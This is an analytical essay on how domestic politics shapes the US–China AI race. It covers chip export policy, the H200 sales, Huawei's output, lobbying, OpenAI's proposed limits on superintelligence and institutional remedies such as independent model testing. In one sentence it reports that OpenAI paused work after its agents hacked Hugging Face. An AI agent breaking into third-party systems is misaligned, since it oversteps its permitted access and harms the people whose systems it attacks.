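*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later study by Nicholas Emery, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, finds that the warning about information depends on the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. When luck also matters, openness often makes the race safer because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard, though teams that discover they are close may still cut corners. AI development so far looks more like a race in which luck matters, since small leads have not produced an outright winner. The original result is therefore a weak reason for governments to hide what they know about the gap.

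Politicians can affect enmity more easily than any other part of the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

Two of those three have done a lot to promote the race. Schmidt chaired the commission that urged Congress to spend more on AI to keep up with China. In January 2025 Wang, who then ran Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

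### Four routes to avoidable risk

#### Misjudging the gap

A leader that wrongly thinks its lead has almost gone may take unnecessary risks. In the two-team race, a leader that is 0.8 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead would accept a 90% chance of disaster when it could have kept the chance to 20%.

Misjudgements of the gap are easy to find, since even expert estimates disagree and many Americans think China is ahead.

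Evidence that such a mistake has made a decision worse is harder to find. Emery and colleagues offer the Manhattan Project as a historical example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, and the Americans went ahead partly because they did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. No public record shows an American official taking a comparable risk with AI because of a wrong estimate of China's progress, so for now this harm is conjecture. Officials could also make the opposite mistake, for example by neglecting security at American labs because they thought China was far behind.

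#### Cutting safety work to save time

There is good evidence that developers feel pressure to hurry. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on new models after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

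This pressure probably comes more from other American companies than from China. OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and its leaders have complained that pausing sets the company back against competitors. In the model, when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. An American lab could therefore feel rushed even if China had no AI industry.

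Competition with China matters more when governments decide whether to require safety work. Abiri fears "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country drops safeguards to avoid falling behind and all of them face the same dangers. He says the Trump administration has also pressed allies to regulate less. The administration's attempts to remove or block AI rules are documented, but nobody has shown that any of those rules would have prevented a particular accident.

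#### Changing the rules too often

A steady ban on chip sales would limit China's compute, while steady sales might keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. A government that keeps switching between the two may get neither benefit, because China acquires some chips and also learns that Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

The US has reversed its policy on chip sales to China more than once since April 2025. The effect on China is less certain, because Beijing already wanted its own chip industry. Some of the changes may have been sensible responses to smuggling or Chinese pressure over rare earths.

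The chip measures that congressional leaders want in the defence bill could make policy steadier. The Business Times expects them to stop a president from trading away chip controls. That would help only if the Commerce Department enforced the measures, and reluctant officials could weaken them even if the law stayed in place.

#### Making agreements politically impossible

If enough politicians treat any deal with Beijing as surrender, a president may be unable to make even a good one. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that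 the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

But attacks like these have not stopped the two governments from talking. Bessent himself soon announced a protocol on AI safety with China, and polls suggest that Republican voters would let Trump negotiate one. There is no good evidence yet that domestic opposition has blocked an AI agreement, perhaps because the two governments have not got far enough to attempt one. The closest documented case of domestic politics getting in the way is the proposed US–China investment board, which had little to do with AI safety.

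Writing chip controls into law could make the rules steadier but this problem worse. A president who wanted to offer China more chips in return for inspections of Chinese AI labs would first need Congress to agree. Being unable to relax the controls alone might help the president drive a harder bargain, but it might also leave the president with nothing to offer.

### How does each country's politics feed the other's?

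After Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, the Chinese government rejected most of the chips. Its position changed several times over the following year.

- **January 2026:** Beijing told companies to stop buying the chip for a while, then to buy it only when "necessary", without defining the word. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that officials had also considered making buyers take a quota of Chinese chips.
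- **July:** Beijing prepared to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts cited by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*
- **August:** The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent. Most of the chips that Washington had licensed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
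- **November:** About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The H200 has about the same raw processing speed as the older H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile represents a lot of computing power. Epoch AI puts Huawei's Horinger site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which means the stockpile could supply

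600,000 ÷ 81,000 ≈ 7

sites of that size. Trump's approval has therefore strengthened Chinese AI much less than critics feared, but that is because of a decision in Beijing. The US government had been willing to let the chips go.

China's part in the rivalry also has domestic causes. Its AI companies badly want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight Nvidia H200s sold unofficially for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain when AI companies cannot buy from Nvidia. Beijing has mostly sided with the chipmakers, while letting in enough foreign chips to keep its AI developers from falling too far behind. It has not shut Nvidia out completely, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip.

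American controls help the Chinese officials who favour self-reliance, because every new restriction is evidence that China cannot count on foreign suppliers. American China hawks and Huawei both want fewer Nvidia chips in China. Even a decision to sell can help those officials if Washington explains it badly. American officials said they wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which may have reassured Americans who doubted the sales. Wccftech's *China Plays “Cat and Mouse” With NVIDIA Once Again* links that remark to Beijing's resistance to the chips. Wccftech is a minor trade site and gives no proof that the remark changed a decision, but the remark would be very useful to a Chinese official who wanted to block imports.

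Hawks in each country can use the other side's statements to support their own arguments. OpenAI warned the White House about 2030, the date in Beijing's 2017 plan, and Trump's AI Action Plan gave Chinese opponents of safety rules similar material. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may start racing if it becomes convinced that America already is. That has not visibly happened, though outsiders see much less of the debate inside the Chinese government than of the debate in Washington.

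Retaliation is a better documented risk. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to seek leverage, possibly even in the Taiwan Strait. China has already used rare earths as leverage. The idea that chip controls could cause a crisis over Taiwan remains conjecture, and China has much older reasons for its policy there.

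### Can domestic pressure lower the risk?

Domestic pressure can also make the competition safer. Public anger about AI probably encouraged Trump to accept the idea of guardrails. Congress can question officials under oath, and it is a stronger check when the two parties cooperate. After the Nvidia scandal, for example, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Jim Banks jointly demanded a national security review of the company's China licences.

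State politics has changed what companies propose. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal rules on frontier AI that would build on the safety laws of California and New York and a pending one in Illinois. OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Without those state laws, Congress would have had less to copy and OpenAI less reason to offer a plan.

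Lobbies with opposite interests can correct each other's claims. Nvidia has an incentive to point out when chip controls help Huawei, and Anthropic to point out when chip sales help Chinese labs. But rival lobbies can also each get part of what they want, as in the logrolling that Jack Snyder described. The AI Action Plan of 2025, for example, promised both more military purchases of AI and lighter regulation. No large company makes its money from inspections or talks with Beijing, so those ideas have fewer paid advocates.

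A lobby can reduce risk even when profit is part of its motive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to spend on safety. The race model partly supports his argument, since a leader who is far ahead has room to be careful. If he is right, Anthropic's campaign for chip controls may lower the danger of an accident, whatever its effect on Anthropic's sales. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake, because he later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers.

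The weakness in his argument is that whoever leads must choose to use that lead for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the Trump administration would. Chip controls could also provoke China or add to the enmity between the two countries, which in the model would reduce the benefit.

### Does restraint have a constituency?

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards improved. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, starting with whether people could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows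 how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

OpenAI's proposal for common limits is a useful test of whether restraint has supporters with any power. A company that expected only to lose from slowing down would be unlikely to suggest it. OpenAI's stated reason is that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and lost ground to competitors. Common limits would let it be careful without falling behind. In the terms of the race model, OpenAI is asking the other teams to agree to choose more safety together, because any team that did so alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage.

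The proposal had precedents within the AI industry. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that by mid-September Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both said AI development needed to slow down. Altman and Pachocki had also called for an international body able to slow the most advanced work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

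Some of OpenAI's actions suggest that it is sincere. The September pause was expensive, and the company has published its own perplexity results even though competitors could learn from them, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But its leaders' political spending is evidence against this. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed some of OpenAI's earlier policy ideas but noted that Brockman was the biggest donor to the super PAC Leading the Future. The super PAC campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote the New York law that OpenAI's June plan would build on. Brockman has since withheld a further donation.

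Common limits could also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. A company that has fallen behind on the most capable models gains if its competitors have to wait, and one that is ahead gains if the rules suit its methods. Amodei's support for slowing down deserves the same suspicion, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer. These motives are a reason to have someone other than the companies choose the measurements, but they would not make the limits a bad idea.

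China makes any such agreement harder to keep. If American labs stopped at a fixed limit while Chinese labs, about seven months behind, kept up their previous pace, the Chinese labs would reach that limit in about seven months, or somewhat later without newer American models to learn from. American companies would then have to persuade Chinese ones to stop too, or let them pull ahead. Chip controls might therefore allow more time for a pause by slowing Chinese labs, but could also make Beijing less willing to join it.

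Restraint already has some support among AI companies, safety groups, the public and the incoming Democratic majority. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) notes that other forces are still pushing to speed AI up. Trump's support for guardrails remains conditional. OpenAI's proposal will be more convincing if the company delays a profitable model because it has reached a limit, or if Brockman starts funding candidates who would write the limits into law.

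## How can policymakers recognise and resist these pressures?

Policymakers can start by asking the same questions about every claim that involves China and AI, whoever makes it. They also need institutions and procedures, such as independent testers and regular licensing reports, that produce honest findings even when powerful people would prefer different ones.

### Six questions for any claim about China and AI

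1. Who gains if people believe it? An interest is a reason to look for better evidence, but it does not make the claim false.
2. Which race does it concern? A lead in chips, models, sales or military use does not prove a lead in the others.
3. Is the evidence independent of those who gain? A figure from a seller, a competitor or a group they fund needs a second source.
4. What would show that the claim is false? If its supporters cannot name anything, it is a poor guide to policy.
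5. What would each kind of error cost? Governments can reverse some mistakes but not others.
6. Would its supporters still accept it if it hurt them? If they drop a principle once it costs them money, it was probably not their real reason.

Qian shows how people go wrong when they generalise from a few examples. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. But several famous researchers have returned to China, which makes China look as if it is winning the contest for talent.

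### Does selling China older chips keep it dependent?

The Trump administration used this claim to defend sales of the H20 and the H200. Nvidia and AMD gain most if people believe it. The US government also gains, because it takes a share of the revenue.

The claim that chip sales keep China dependent on US suppliers is about the chip market. Even if it is true, the same sales help Chinese developers compete to build better models, so its supporters have to show that the benefit of dependence outweighs that help.

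The official evidence for the claim looks weak. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, US officials had concluded that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. In that case, H200 sales would mostly have taken business from Huawei. But the same article mentions reports that Huawei was preparing to make only 600,000.

Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce far less computing power than Nvidia. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia would therefore produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei. By 2028, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times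 as much in total.

If the claim were true, Chinese companies would buy American chips when Washington allowed it. But Beijing has kept most of the H200s out, and Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) concluded in June that American companies would no longer dominate the Chinese chip market. It is also hard to make China dependent on American chips if Beijing knows that is the plan. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes Chinese online commentary saying that officials saw the H200 offer as an attempt to make China dependent again. Such commentary is weak evidence of what officials think, but it is consistent with their decision to keep most of the chips out.

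Supporters can reply that Chinese companies still want Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer them for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. But it also says developers can train models on Chinese chips at a higher cost, so they want Western chips more than they need them.

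The United States cannot take back chips it has sold if the claim turns out to be wrong. Refusing to sell would also be hard to undo if the claim is right, because Nvidia would lose revenue and Huawei would gain time to improve its software. Sales may also hurt American buyers, since the Institute for Progress (IFP) finds strong evidence that making new H200s for China would use manufacturing capacity they need. IFP favours controls, but it lists questions that BIS could ask licence applicants to check this finding.

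A 2025 proposal could test whether supporters would accept the principle when it works against them. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted to let China buy only chips that were at most slightly better than the best it could mass-produce. The limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that Moolenaar thought even the H20 was too good, so this limit would also have ruled out the stronger H200.

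Moolenaar's limit would give Chinese companies a reason to keep buying American chips while adding little to what they could do without those chips. It would also cost Nvidia a lot of sales, so the company's argument about dependence would be much easier to believe if it supported the limit.

### Does any chip sale let China catch up?

Few people defend this claim in its strongest form. At a hearing in January 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China would "likely overtake us" if Nvidia's chips were "sold freely" there. Mast was talking about unlimited sales. Other lawmakers and expert witnesses at the hearing disputed that China was about to take the lead, though they all warned that more American chips would help it, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

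Politicians who want to look tough on China gain if people believe the claim, and so do American AI developers, cloud companies and Huawei.

There is good evidence that large chip sales to China would matter. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's. Its article supports export controls, so a second source is useful, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output also support this conclusion.

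The number of chips makes a big difference. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months. Suppose a Chinese company already has the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, and that an H200 adds about as much as an H100. Buying 10,000 H200s would multiply its compute by 1.1, which would move it forward by

13 × log(1.1) ÷ log(16) ≈ 0.4 months

or about two weeks. Buying 150,000, the number that Commerce approved for Tencent, would multiply its compute by 2.5:

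13 × log(2.5) ÷ log(16) ≈ 4.3 months

The company's starting point is invented, and the estimate behind the formula comes from a group that favours controls. The example still shows why talking about "any" sale is misleading.

A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a complete ban on chip sales would leave China another important way to catch up.

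The licensing figures do not disprove the claim. Commerce approved 879,000 advanced chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese models did not catch up, but Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that buyers had received none of the chips by May. A fairer test began in August, when the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent. The claim will look weaker if their models improve no faster than those of Chinese companies without the chips.

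If Washington acts on the claim and it is wrong, American companies lose sales and the president has one less thing to offer Beijing. Ignoring the claim if it is right could let China gain military capabilities that no later ban would remove.

In an essay that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Anyone who supports chip controls for this reason should be able to say how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic, for instance, could show that it would accept a sacrifice, and make its case for controls more convincing, by promising to delay its own models once the lead reached 12 months.

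Before basing policy on either claim, officials need to know how many chips a sale involves, how good they are, who will use them, and how soon China could make its own.

### Which remedies existed in December 2026?

| Remedy | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent measurement of Chinese AI | CAISI tests models, and bills for regular reports are pending |
| Recorded dissents | Normal practice in intelligence estimates, which are mostly secret |
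| Competing analysis teams | A 2004 law calls for alternative analysis where appropriate |
| Disclosure and recusal | In force for officials, with waivers, but not for informal advisers |
| Licensing data | Commerce must report some licences to Congress each year |
| Expiry dates on controls | Possible in the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Congressional review of licences | In the House version of the same bill, but the final text is unpublished |
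| One coordinator | Jay Clayton has led AI policy at the White House since October |

### Independent tests of Chinese AI

A good test stops developers and governments from choosing the results that suit them. CAISI picked its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it knew the scores, and included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. The model was about two months behind the best American models according to DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind in CAISI's tests.

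Chinese state media have an interest in reporting a small gap. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. This figure does not contradict CAISI's, because a small percentage difference in scores can represent many months of work.

CAISI's results need checking too, because its parent department also runs the export controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that an independent index showed a steady gap while CAISI showed a widening one.

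Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI roughly agree on how far models lag at hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models, including two Chinese ones, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) put GLM-5.2's lag at hacking at about four months, two months less than the model's overall lag.

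In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. On a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also states its limits, including that the model's overall hacking score comes from a single set of 41 tasks. The institutes published these results a month after White House officials told CAISI to stop releasing assessments. A foreign partner may make it harder for either government to withhold an awkward result.

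Compute is harder to measure than models that anyone can download and test. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require official reports each year for three years on how many AI chips China makes, how much compute its five most capable organisations have, and how well its models perform. But the bill expires with this Congress in January unless it passes, and one of its two sponsors, Jon Husted, lost his election.

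A draft House spending bill would make the State Department measure China's progress with "independent, publicly available benchmarks", according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). Outsiders can check results from public tests, but developers can also train their models to pass them, so the best reports would use both public and secret tests.

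### Recorded dissents and the warning of Team B

American intelligence agencies can record their disagreement in a joint estimate, as the Army did over the missile gap. This helps only if decision-makers notice the dissent. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the finding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The version of the estimate the government published that month left out this objection.

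Estimates of Chinese AI should therefore give the most likely figure, the range and any dissents in the summary. Officials who fear blame would then find it harder to pass on only the most alarming figure.

Governments can also ask a second team to study the same evidence. The most famous attempt was in 1976, when CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts, who became known as Team B, write their own assessments of the Soviet Union. Critics such as Albert Wohlstetter had accused the intelligence agencies of underestimating Soviet forces, with some justification.

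The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. Nearly all its members already favoured a harder line. They argued that CIA analysts wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and believed it could win a nuclear war.

Some of the panel's forecasts were badly wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of Team B, has pointed out that it predicted the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the real number. The panel also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. This reasoning leaves no answer to the question of what would show the claim to be false, because the panel treated even a lack of evidence as support for it.

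Details of the report reached newspapers within weeks and helped opponents of arms control. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee supported the idea of competing analysis, but criticised this panel for representing only one side.

A team assessing Chinese AI could avoid some of these mistakes by including people who disagree about export controls. Each member could make a written forecast of how far behind US models Chinese models will be in a year, and CAISI's later tests would show whose forecast was most accurate.

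### Advisers with money at stake

Federal law makes it a crime for officials, including part-time ones, to work on a particular matter that would affect their own finances. But broad policy advice often falls outside this rule, and the government can grant waivers, as it did for David Sacks. Many part-time officials file financial reports that the public cannot see. These rules don't cover people outside government, such as Elon Musk, who was not an official when he advised the president on Megaspeed by phone.

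Disclosure can help the public spot a conflict of interest, but it does not necessarily improve the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who earned more if the guesses were too high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. The experiment did not involve policymakers, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

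Strict recusal would exclude many of the people who know most about chips and AI models, because they often work for companies that sell them. A government that heard only from people with no financial stake would make more technical mistakes. A sensible compromise is to let experts with a stake explain the technology in public and answer their critics, but keep them out of the decision. Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei could both tell officials what a chip can do, for example, while officials alone would set export limits.

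### Licensing data

In August 2025 Trump signed a law that requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on some export licences. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), the report covers applications for recipients that are both in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on the Entity List or a list of military users. Being on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies does not count, so the law may miss many sales of AI chips.

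The Commerce Department must now send Congress some export licensing information without being asked, but the law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that Congress could already request this information. The public still sees only totals, according to OurCongress, a site that tracks legislation.

An older law lets the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee demand the licence files themselves, as *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from Rep. Meeks's office, explains. In November, Mast used powers under that law to publish the figures on 879,000 chips. They showed that Commerce had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to ship, and that 31% of the approved chips were for four companies on the Pentagon's list.

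Mast, who opposes the sales, chose when to release the data. He released it during the Nvidia scandal, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and six months after the period it covered had ended. Releasing such data on a fixed timetable would stop politicians from choosing the moment most useful to them.

Commerce could publish the number of chips it approves for export, by type and country, every six months, and show Congress the customers' names in private. Companies and officials have reasonable concerns that licensing records could reveal customers, prices and intelligence sources, but these do not justify withholding everything. Commerce should also report deliveries, because approvals alone made the H200 sales look much larger than they were.

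### Expiry dates and congressional review

An expiry date is meant to force a government to decide whether a control still makes sense, but the record is discouraging. The main export control law of the Cold War lapsed in 2001, and Congress did not replace it until 2018. In the meantime, presidents kept the controls in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year.

The AI OVERWATCH Act may also include a time limit. Eastland reports that it would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues described a November draft as a permanent ban. An 18-month ban would come up for renewal in mid-2028, when there should be better evidence about Huawei's production. Each renewal would also give lobbyists another chance to influence the decision, so Congress should require a public assessment before it votes.

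The House version of the bill would also let Congress block individual licences. Mast compared this with the rules for selling weapons abroad, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Through 2025, Congress had never stopped an arms sale by passing a joint resolution. It came close in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.

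The power still had some effect, because Reagan removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package to win votes. Reviewing chip licences would probably work the same way, making a president explain or reduce a sale more often than it stopped one.

Sacks opposed the bill and agreed with a post saying it would limit Trump's ability to position the United States against China. He was right that it would make quick deals harder, but the bill would restrict presidents only modestly, since they could veto the resolution.

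Delay is a more practical objection. Licences took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to the July letter from the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The letter also says the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff. Giving Congress 30 days' notice could lengthen a typical application by about half. Congress could limit the delay by reviewing only large orders of advanced chips and paying for more licensing officers.

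### A coordinator who can finish the job

Clayton's appointment puts one person in charge of AI policy, but agencies may not follow that person's direction. The White House "drug czar", a post that dates from 1988, can review other agencies' drug budgets but cannot run those agencies. During the Megaspeed dispute, Commerce did not publish the listing even after several approvals from the president.

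A deadline might help more than appointing another official. For example, a company could go on the Entity List automatically 30 days after an interagency committee voted to add it, unless the president objected in writing. The president could still delay the listing until after a summit, but would have to take responsibility for the delay.

A powerful coordinator, especially one who oversees the intelligence agencies as Clayton does, could also silence useful disagreement. That risk would be lower if departments could send their dissents directly to the president and the congressional intelligence committees.

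### How should politicians talk about the threat?

Rosenberg advises politicians to describe the threat from China "as accurately and narrowly as possible" and not to attach it to unrelated causes. A senator could say that Chinese models are about seven months behind and that a particular licence would give one company 150,000 more chips. That is more useful than saying China is about to win. The same advice implies that OpenAI should have argued for training on copyrighted work without mentioning China.

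Appeals to fear are hard to resist because they often work. In 2022, Senator Todd Young promoted a bill to subsidise chip factories by telling Americans it was "time to go on the offensive" against China, and Congress passed it. Rosenberg accepts that politicians sometimes need to talk about the danger, but suggests they also try other arguments, such as economic opportunity. Nobody can enforce this advice, but journalists and political opponents can make exaggeration more embarrassing by asking for figures.

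Accusing someone of threat inflation can also be lobbying. Weapons makers gain when people believe warnings about a rival, but a company that sells chips to China benefits if warnings about those chips are dismissed. Critics who cannot prove that someone inflated a threat can still challenge the estimate of that threat and offer a better one.
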